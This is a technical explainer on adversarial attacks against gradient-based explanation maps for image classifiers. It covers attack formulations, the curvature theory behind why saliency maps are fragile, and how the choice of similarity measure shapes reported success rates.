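# Success rates and failure modes of adversarial attacks on gradient-based explanations

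## Gradient-based explanations and what an attack on them tries to do

A gradient-based explanation uses the derivatives of a machine-learning model to score how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction. The scores, one per input feature, form an explanation map, which people usually draw as a heatmap over the image when the model is an image classifier. Developers use these maps to debug models, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to an automated diagnosis. An adversarial attack on the explanation is a search for a slightly changed input that gets the same prediction but a very different map.

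Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran some of the earliest attacks of this kind. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, they give the example of a pathology image. A model labels the image malignant and the map highlights one region, so the clinician takes a biopsy there. A second image that looks identical to the first gets the same label, but its map highlights a different region, so the clinician would take the biopsy from there instead.

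### Scores and gradients

An image classifier receives an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each feature $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ features. From these numbers the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x).$$

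Most classifiers then pass the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities adding up to one. Explanation methods commonly use the scores from before this step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) does so when generating images that maximise a class's score. It avoids the probabilities because the probability of "dog" can rise just from the scores of the other classes falling.

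The partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the score for class $c$ changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and all other features stay fixed. The $d$ partial derivatives together form the gradient of the score. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, so the simplest explanation maps take little more computation than the prediction itself.

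### From the gradient to an explanation map

Write $h(x)$ for the explanation map of input $x$, $h_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$, and $c$ for the predicted class. The plain gradient is the simplest map:

$$h_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of the gradient as an explanation with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much feature $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image.

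Small differences in how the scores are calculated produce different maps. To get one score per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among the pixel's colour values, whereas *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) adds up the absolute values. Ghorbani and colleagues divide every map by the sum of its scores, so that an attack gains nothing by scaling all the scores by the same factor. Testers have to state these rules because an attack that works against one version of the gradient map may not work against another.

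Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$h_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly what feature $i$ contributes to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the plain gradient with a toy model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The plain gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 500, which reverses the ranking. Both maps are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of investing a little more, while the product describes how much each investment contributes to the predicted total.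 However, a feature with value zero always scores zero under gradient times input, so if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*.

Both maps break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-feature function $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero. The gradient and gradient times input therefore give the feature no credit, even though setting it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image:

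$$h_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt.$$

The integral averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the distance between the two in feature $i$. In the example, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the feature gets a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores of integrated gradients always add up to this change, $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for it.

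Attributions can depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½, and with baseline $(1, 0)$, the second feature gets all of the attribution. If a tester used different baselines for the original and changed inputs, the map would change even without an attack.

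SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$h_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \xi_k)}{\partial x_i},$$

where each $\xi_k$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Judging by eye, they found that a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of the pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that more than about 50 copies changed little. The noise makes the map itself random. Two runs on the same image differ slightly, and a tester has to fix the noise or measure this variation before crediting a difference to an attack. Versions of the method also differ. Sarpong and Commey write it with absolute values inside the average, and they show that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model.

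Three further methods appear in many attack experiments. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values, rather than with respect to the pixels. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. For common networks, the result is a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this down to the input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also works backwards but distributes the difference between the network's output on the actual input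 and its output on a reference input.

LRP and DeepLIFT do not strictly use gradients, as the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) notes, but they are closely related to methods that do. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the derivative $f'(z)$ at every nonlinear unit $f$. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common form of LRP, the ε-rule, is equivalent to replacing this derivative with $f(z)/z$ and multiplying the result by the input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with $(f(z) - f(\bar{z}))/(z - \bar{z})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the unit's value on the reference input, and multiplies the result by the input's difference from the reference. Many networks use the ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, for which both $f(z)/z$ and the derivative are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network with no other nonlinearities, the ε-rule and gradient times input therefore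 produce the same map, so an attack that changes one also changes the other. This equivalence does not hold for every form of LRP. For example, it does not hold for the variant that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, which passes relevance only along positive weights.

### The attack as a constrained problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attack as a maximisation with two constraints:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(h(x),\, h(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{class}(x + \delta) = \text{class}(x).$$

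- $x$ is the original input, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of $d$ numbers that the attack adds to the features.
- $h(x)$ and $h(x + \delta)$ are the explanation maps of the original and the changed input, from the same method with the same settings.
- $D$ is a number that grows as the two maps become less alike, for example the count of pixels that drop out of the 1,000 highest-scored.
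- $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, so no single feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$.
- The last condition keeps the predicted label the same.

Requiring only that the predicted label stay the same allows the model's confidence to fall from 99% to 51%, and a changed map would then be less surprising. Dombrowski and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires the whole vector of class outputs to stay approximately constant.

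Ordinary adversarial examples instead aim to change the label. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) lays out the options for an attacker whose victim sees both the label and the explanation: change the label, the explanation, or both. A person who can judge the input may notice a wrong label, but an attack that changes only the explanation doesn't introduce one.

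People can also change explanations by altering the model, for instance by fine-tuning its weights or poisoning its training data (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey). From here on, "attack" means a search that changes only the input.

### The perturbation budget

Ghorbani and colleagues show attacks with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual scale for colour values, which runs from 0 to 255. A value of 120 may then become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because colour values cannot be negative. Many programs rescale colour values to the range from 0 to 1, where the same $\varepsilon$ is $8/255 \approx 0.031$. The scale matters when reading a published $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-1 scale would allow any colour value to become any other.

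The limit applies to each feature separately, so an attack may change all 150,528 features by the full amount at once. On the 0-to-1 scale, such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 12.2. A limit of 12.2 on the Euclidean length alone would also let the attack switch 148 colour values from zero to full brightness, which a viewer could easily see as specks. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the per-feature limit because it tightly controls how much any one feature can change. Other work on adversarial examples limits the Euclidean length or the number of changed pixels.

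Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the greatest possible difference between the maps never shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its budget.

### Kinds of attack

The maximisation above describes an untargeted attack: any large change of the map will do. A targeted attack tries to produce a map that the attacker has chosen. Dombrowski and colleagues changed a picture of a dog so that its explanation map closely matched that of a cat picture, and in another example the map displayed a sentence announcing the manipulation. With $h^t$ for the chosen map, $x'$ for the changed input and $g$ for the vector of class outputs, their attack minimises

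$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where the weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search holds the outputs in place. This expression contains no $\varepsilon$. Dombrowski and colleagues required the perturbation to be small and measured afterwards how similar the two images were. Ghorbani and colleagues use the word "targeted" more loosely, for an attack that moves the scores into a chosen region, such as the cloud above a truck, and leaves the rest of the map open.

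If the chosen map is very different from the original, a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack at the same budget. But an attack may fail to reproduce the chosen map and still change the original completely, so a low success rate for targeted attacks is poor evidence that maps are stable.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can compute. A white-box attack can compute derivatives inside the model and uses them to find the direction in which the map changes fastest. Because a gradient-based map already consists of derivatives, this takes second derivatives of the score. A query-only attack submits inputs and sees only the predictions and explanation maps that come back. The simplest version randomly shifts every colour value up or down by $\varepsilon$, which Ghorbani and colleagues used as a baseline for their own attacks. A team that tests its own model normally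 has white-box access. If it runs just query-only attacks and they fail, it has learned little about what an attacker with derivatives could find.

### What a tester has to settle

A tester runs the search on a sample of inputs and reports a success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attack worked.

1. What counts as success? The maximisation yields a number for each input, and turning it into a yes or no takes a success criterion: a similarity measure, a threshold and the constraints.
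2. How should the search run? Few models allow anyone to solve the problem exactly, so the result depends on the algorithm, its starting points and the number of steps.
3. Why did a search fail? A failed attack ends without an input that meets the criterion. Perhaps no such input exists within the budget, or perhaps the search was too weak to find it.
4. What does the result say about trust? An explanation is robust if no allowed perturbation can change its map by more than a stated amount, and faithful if the map correctly reflects what the model's output depends on. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust, and its maps would be useless.

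## Why a small change to the input can change the explanation

A gradient describes a model at a single point, and the gradient at a neighbouring point need not be similar. A model with two inputs is enough to show this, and its numbers can be checked by hand.

### The larger of two numbers

Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

and treat it as the score of the predicted class. The second form is a network with one ReLU unit, which receives $x_1 - x_2$, plus a direct connection from $x_2$ to the output. Where $x_1$ is larger, the output equals $x_1$ and the gradient is (1, 0). Where $x_2$ is larger, the gradient is (0, 1). The switch happens abruptly on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the function has a kink.

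The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) differ by only 0.01 in each feature, and the output is 1.00 at both. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so all of the credit moves from the first feature to the second. Both maps are correct. At the first input, for example, a tiny change to $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Ghorbani and colleagues also say that in their attacks on image classifiers, the gradient correctly measures the sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and the fragility is a property of the network.

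With a zero baseline, the integrated gradients map swaps in the same way, from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the line from (0, 0) to each input stays on one side of the kink and averaging the gradient along it changes nothing. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the two maps are much closer, at (0.50, 0) and about (0.48, 0.02), because the path to the second input crosses the kink only in its last 2%. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that for a common class of functions, including ones built with ReLU or max, integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that no fixed multiple of the change in the input limits the change in the map.

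At (3, 1) the situation is different. If each feature changes by less than 1, $x_1$ stays above 2 and $x_2$ stays below 2, so the gradient is (1, 0) at every input that the attack can reach. That argument is a certificate, a proof that no input within the budget changes the map. (Integrated gradients give $(x_1, 0)$ throughout this region, so the first score follows the input but still takes all of the credit.)

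The gradient of this function cannot switch while the budget is below half the gap between the features. At (1.00, 0.99), half the gap is 0.005, so an attack with a budget of 0.004 must fail, however good the search. With a budget of 0.006, it can reach (0.994, 0.996), where the gradient has switched and the output has fallen to 0.996. If the attack has to keep the output at exactly 1.00, it must raise $x_2$ by the full 0.01, which doubles the budget it needs.

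### Smoothing the kink

The softplus function is a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the gradient of the example becomes

$$\nabla f_\beta = \big(\sigma(\beta(x_1 - x_2)),\;\; 1 - \sigma(\beta(x_1 - x_2))\big).$$

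The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the switch happens. The first score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x_1 - x_2$ grows by about $4.4/\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the function approaches the original one.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.005 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.050 |
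| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.462 |
| 1,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 0.9999 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

With $\beta = 1$ the scores barely move, but the ranking still reverses. A tester who checks only which feature ranks first would record a complete change, even though comparing the scores would show almost none. Smoothing reduces how far the scores move, but it doesn't stop two nearly equal scores from swapping order. To protect the ranking, a developer can also widen the gaps between the scores. The training method R2ET, from *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), widens these gaps directly, without accounting for curvature.

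The drawback of smoothing is that it changes the function. With $\beta = 1$, the smoothed function outputs about 1.69 at (1.00, 0.99), where the ReLU model outputs 1.00. At (3, 1) its gradient is (0.88, 0.12), although small changes in $x_2$ there do not affect the ReLU model's output. Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing only the explanation and using the ReLU network for predictions. The explanation map is then steadier, but it describes a slightly different model from the one in use.

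They also prove that, for a network with one layer, softplus smoothing is equivalent to averaging the ReLU gradient over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, with noise that closely resembles a Gaussian. This is nearly SmoothGrad, and a smaller $\beta$ corresponds to more noise. In the max example, averaging over very many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature gives (0.528, 0.472) at the first input, close to the row for $\beta = 10$. With only 50 copies, the first score is the share of copies in which $x_1$ is larger, and the ranking is reversed in about three runs out of ten, even without an attack.

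### The first-order estimate

For any smooth score $S$, a Taylor expansion estimates how much the gradient changes under a small perturbation $\delta$:

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. It records how fast each partial derivative changes as each feature moves.

A linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere, so its Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change its gradient map. Gradient times input can change because its map $w_i x_i$ includes the input, but changing feature $i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its value in the map by at most $|w_i|\,\varepsilon$. An attack on a gradient map can therefore work only if the model curves or has kinks.

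For the smoothed max function, writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(\beta(x_1 - x_2))$,

$$H = \beta\,\sigma(1 - \sigma) \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the same amount to both features does not change the gradient, and moving them in opposite directions changes it fastest. The perturbation in the example is $\delta = (-0.01, 0.01)$. With $\beta = 1$, the Hessian estimate of the change in each score is 0.005, which matches the true change. With $\beta = 100$, the estimate is 0.39 and the true change is 0.46. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the estimate is only 0.0009, while the true change is 0.9999. This last estimate fails because the region where the gradient switches is so narrow that the starting point lies outside it, where the Hessian is nearly zero.

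In a ReLU network this failure is the normal case. The score is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The estimate predicts no change at all. A small Hessian at the original input is therefore no evidence that the map is robust. (It is also why attacks on such networks usually compute their search direction on a softplus copy.)

How much an explanation changes depends heavily on which output it explains. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, differentiate the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the score. Because the softmax is curved, this gradient varies even within regions where a ReLU network is linear. The extra curvature fades as the predicted probability approaches one.

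A guarantee needs the largest curvature anywhere near the input. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive one for a model with a single unit, $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$:

$$\|\nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x)\| \le \max_z |g''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|.$$

The second derivative of softplus is $\beta\sigma(\beta z)(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$, which has its maximum, $\beta/4$, at the kink. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses this formula to bound the Hessian of deep networks. The bound also applies to the smoothed max function, with $w = (1, -1)$, because the direct connection from $x_2$ adds only a constant to the gradient. At $\beta = 1$, the bound allows a change of length 0.0071, which is the true value. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, it allows 7.1, while the true change is 1.4. So with a sharp kink, the estimate is far too low and the bound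 is far too high.

### Why many input features can make it worse

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that images are vulnerable partly because they have so many features. They use the same single-unit model, $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and the first-order change in the gradient is $g''(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot \delta)\,w$. Dividing the change in a feature's score by the score itself gives the relative change:

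$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} \; (w \cdot \delta).$$

Suppose the attack shifts every feature by the full budget in the direction of its weight's sign, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Then $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the Euclidean length of $w$ is fixed at 1, the sum $\sum_i |w_i|$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$, which it reaches when all the weights have equal size. $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a 32×32 colour image ($d = 3{,}072$) and about 388 for a 224×224 one. To the extent that the first-order estimate holds, the same $\varepsilon$ could therefore have about seven times the relative effect on the larger image.

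The word "could" matters, because the argument rests on several conditions:

- The weights must be spread over many features. If a few features carry nearly all of the weight, the sum stays small however large $d$ is.
- The budget must apply to each feature separately, so that the total perturbation grows with the image. Under a limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the product $w \cdot \delta$ can never exceed that length, and the dependence on $d$ disappears.
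- The ratio $g''/g'$ must not shrink as $d$ grows. Ghorbani and colleagues assume this on the grounds that data preprocessing and weight decay keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ fixed.

In the single-unit model that Ghorbani and colleagues use to explain the attacks, the relative change is the same for every feature, so the ranking of features does not change. Nor does the map, once they normalise it, so no attack on this model could succeed by their own measures. They acknowledge a related weakness in this model, where the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most.

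To move credit between features, a model needs at least two parts with different weight vectors. In the max example, the direct connection from $x_2$ supplies the second part. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues work out a network with two layers, $S(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another. The gradient changes by

$$\sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot \delta)\, w_j.$$

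A perturbation along one vector $w_k$ rescales the contribution of unit $k$ and leaves the others unchanged, so it can change the ranking. For a given length, the perturbation that changes the gradient most points along a single $w_k$. The perturbation that changes the score most points along the gradient, which generally mixes all the $w_j$. Because these directions differ, an attack can change the map a lot while changing the score less. To check this on a real model, researchers retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with softplus units and measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 images. They concluded that the fragility of the map and the fragility of the score can be orthogonal.

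This two-layer calculation explains better than the first one why attacks can preserve the label, but it does not include the growth with $\sqrt{d}$. Ghorbani and colleagues found small CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet images, as the dimension argument predicts, but the two experiments also used different networks.

### Curvature along the surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues start from the requirement that the attack leave the output unchanged. All inputs with the same output for the predicted class form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If the gradient turns sharply as an attack moves along the surface, the surface must bend sharply.

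For the max function at output 1.00, the "surface" is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The input (1.00, 0.99) lies on one line and (0.99, 1.00) on the other. The gradient is constant along each line and turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Softplus rounds the corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler.

The theorem concerns the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, where $g$ is the output for the predicted class. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

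$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature near $p$ in absolute value, which is the fastest rate at which the direction perpendicular to the surface turns per unit of distance. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ within the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights.

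The proof first bounds the Hessian of a softplus network by $\beta$ times a sum of products of weight norms. The curvature is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so a lower limit on that length turns the bound on the Hessian into a bound on the curvature. Adding up the curvature bound along the shortest path between two points on the surface then limits how much the gradient's direction can change between them.

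In the smoothed max example, the largest curvature is about $0.71\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the first inequality gives an upper bound of 0.010 on the change, which matches the true change. With $\beta = 100$, the bound is about 1.0 and the true change is 0.84. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the bound is more than 10, which is no restriction because two vectors of length one cannot differ by more than 2.

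The theorem has conditions that limit its use in a test:

- It covers softplus networks only. For a ReLU network $\beta$ is infinite, and so is the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues motivate the theorem with the kinks of ReLU networks, but it guarantees nothing about the ReLU networks that they attacked.
- Both inputs must have the same output. An attack that only has to keep the label can leave the surface.
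- The distance runs along the surface, and on a strongly curved surface it can be much greater than the distance between the two images. A small perturbation budget therefore does not by itself make the right-hand side small.
- The length of the gradient must stay above a positive minimum throughout the neighbourhood, and the part of the surface inside the neighbourhood must be connected.

The constant $C$ is also far too large to certify a deep network. In a network with 16 layers whose weight matrices all have norm 10, the largest product in the sum is $10^{32}$. The theorem gives an upper limit, so high curvature doesn't prove that an attack exists.

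The bound is more useful as a guide to what should make explanations more robust, namely smaller weights and smoother units. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), trained networks with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with softplus units and with a penalty on the Hessian, and found that all three made explanations more robust. This supports the link between curvature and fragility, but it doesn't make the bound tighter.

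### Explanation methods other than the plain gradient

For integrated gradients, curvature is only part of the story. In the single-unit model, Bhusal and colleagues bound the change of the map by

$$\Big( \max_z |g'(z)|\, \|w\| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_z |g''(z)|\, \|w\|^2\, \|x - \bar{x}\| \Big)\, \|x' - x\|.$$

The first term arises because the method multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline $\bar{x}$, which the perturbation also changes. The second term has a factor of ½ because the shift in the path grows from zero at the baseline to the perturbation's full size at the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) derives the same two terms in a bound on how the model's response along the path changes, for any model with bounded slope and curvature. With a ReLU the second term is infinite, so the bound does not contradict the swap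 in the max example.

Dombrowski and colleagues left layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to future work. An LRP explanation depends on how the network computes its function. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) builds $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from three hidden ReLU units that compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The LRP rule that passes relevance only along positive weights then gives (0.505, 0.495) at the first input and (0.495, 0.505) at the second. The map changes smoothly, even though the gradient of the same function jumps. But if a unit in the network takes the maximum directly, as in a max-pooling layer, the usual rule assigns all the relevance to the larger input, and the map jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

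In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that, in networks of linear, ReLU and max units, gradient times input can jump when a single ReLU unit switches on, and that the size of the jump does not shrink with the perturbation. The positive-weight rule stays continuous at that point. They also prove that every LRP rule they study can jump when a different input to a max unit becomes the largest. On the image classifier VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ changed the gradient-times-input map by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06–0.11%. Continuity does not guarantee robustness, because a continuous map can still change very steeply. Dombrowski and colleagues successfully attacked the positive-weight rule on VGG-16 too.

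Attention weights are the shares of attention that a transformer network assigns to different parts of its input. Maps built from these weights are not derivatives of the output, so curvature does not explain their fragility. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that these maps' robustness depends on how strongly an attack can concentrate the attention on a few parts of the input.

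## Choosing what counts as a successful attack

An attack on a label succeeds if the label changes. Explanation maps, however, nearly always change a little when the input changes, so a tester has to decide how much change counts as success. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, warn that a similarity measure that is too sensitive exaggerates how vulnerable an explanation method is, and that one that is too coarse understates it.

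### Seven measures on one pair of maps

Suppose a model has ten features and an attack changes the explanation map as follows.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The attack lowers the scores of features 1 to 3, raises those of features 4 to 6, and barely changes those of the last four. The score of feature $i$ is $a_i$ before the attack and $b_i$ after it.

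The top-k intersection is $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$, where $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scored features before and after the attack. The top three are features 1, 2 and 3 before the attack and 4, 5 and 6 after it, so the top-3 intersection is 0. The top-6 intersection is 1 because the same six features lead in both maps. The measure does not depend on the order within the top $k$, the size of the scores or anything below rank $k$. Two unrelated rankings of $d$ features share $k/d$ of their top $k$ features on average, so the chance level depends on both $k$ and $d$. It is about 2% for the top 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, and about 13% for the top 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. An intersection of 0.15 is close to chance on MNIST but well above chance on the larger image.

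Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. If $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}.$$

Six features move by three ranks each, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \cdot 54/990 \approx 0.67$. This measure counts all ranks equally, which is a weakness because most pixels in an image have scores near zero, and their order can be mostly noise. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares predicted and measured influences inside a diffusion model. For the text part of the model, the median correlation was 0.56 for Spearman and 0.76 for Pearson, because noise decided the order of pairs with similar predicted values. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found Spearman less stable than the squared Pearson correlation when many scores were near zero. The formula above assumes that no two scores are equal, which is often false for Grad-CAM, since it sets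 all negative values to zero.

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of features. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both maps and $D$ pairs in opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2} = \frac{36 - 9}{45} = 0.60.$$

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Spearman rank correlation for overall trends and Kendall rank correlation for the ranking within individual explanations, because Kendall responds more to local swaps.

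Papers use the name "Kendall" for different formulas. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs that keep their order, which gives 36/45 = 0.80. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) prints a formula that counts the positions at which the two ranked lists hold different features. Six of the ten positions differ, so the similarity is 0.40. Under this formula, the similarity falls to zero if one new feature enters at the top and pushes all the others down one place.

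The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}} \approx 0.75.$$

Pearson correlation does not change when all the scores in a map are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares models' maps with human gaze, uses it to check whether high and low scores occur in the same places. But a few very large scores can dominate the correlation. If the model had an eleventh feature with a score of 1.00 in both maps, the correlation would be 0.99, even though the scores of the other ten features would have changed exactly as before. Cosine similarity uses the same formula without subtracting the means, and it gives 0.93 for the original ten features. It cannot be negative when all scores are positive.

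The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}.$$

Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. With all ten features in one window and both constants set to zero, the value is 0.74. The constants prevent division by very small numbers, but they can invalidate a test when the scores are small. A common default for values between 0 and 1 is $c_2 = 0.0009$. In a map whose 50,176 scores add up to one, the variances are thousands of times smaller than $c_2$, so two maps with no highlighted pixel in common can have an SSIM above 0.99. The tester has to rescale the maps before computing SSIM and report how.

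The mean squared error, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$, is 0.0019 in the example. It has a similar problem with scale. Two maps of a 224×224 image that each spread all their score evenly over 1,000 pixels, with no pixels in common, have a mean squared error of only 0.00000004.

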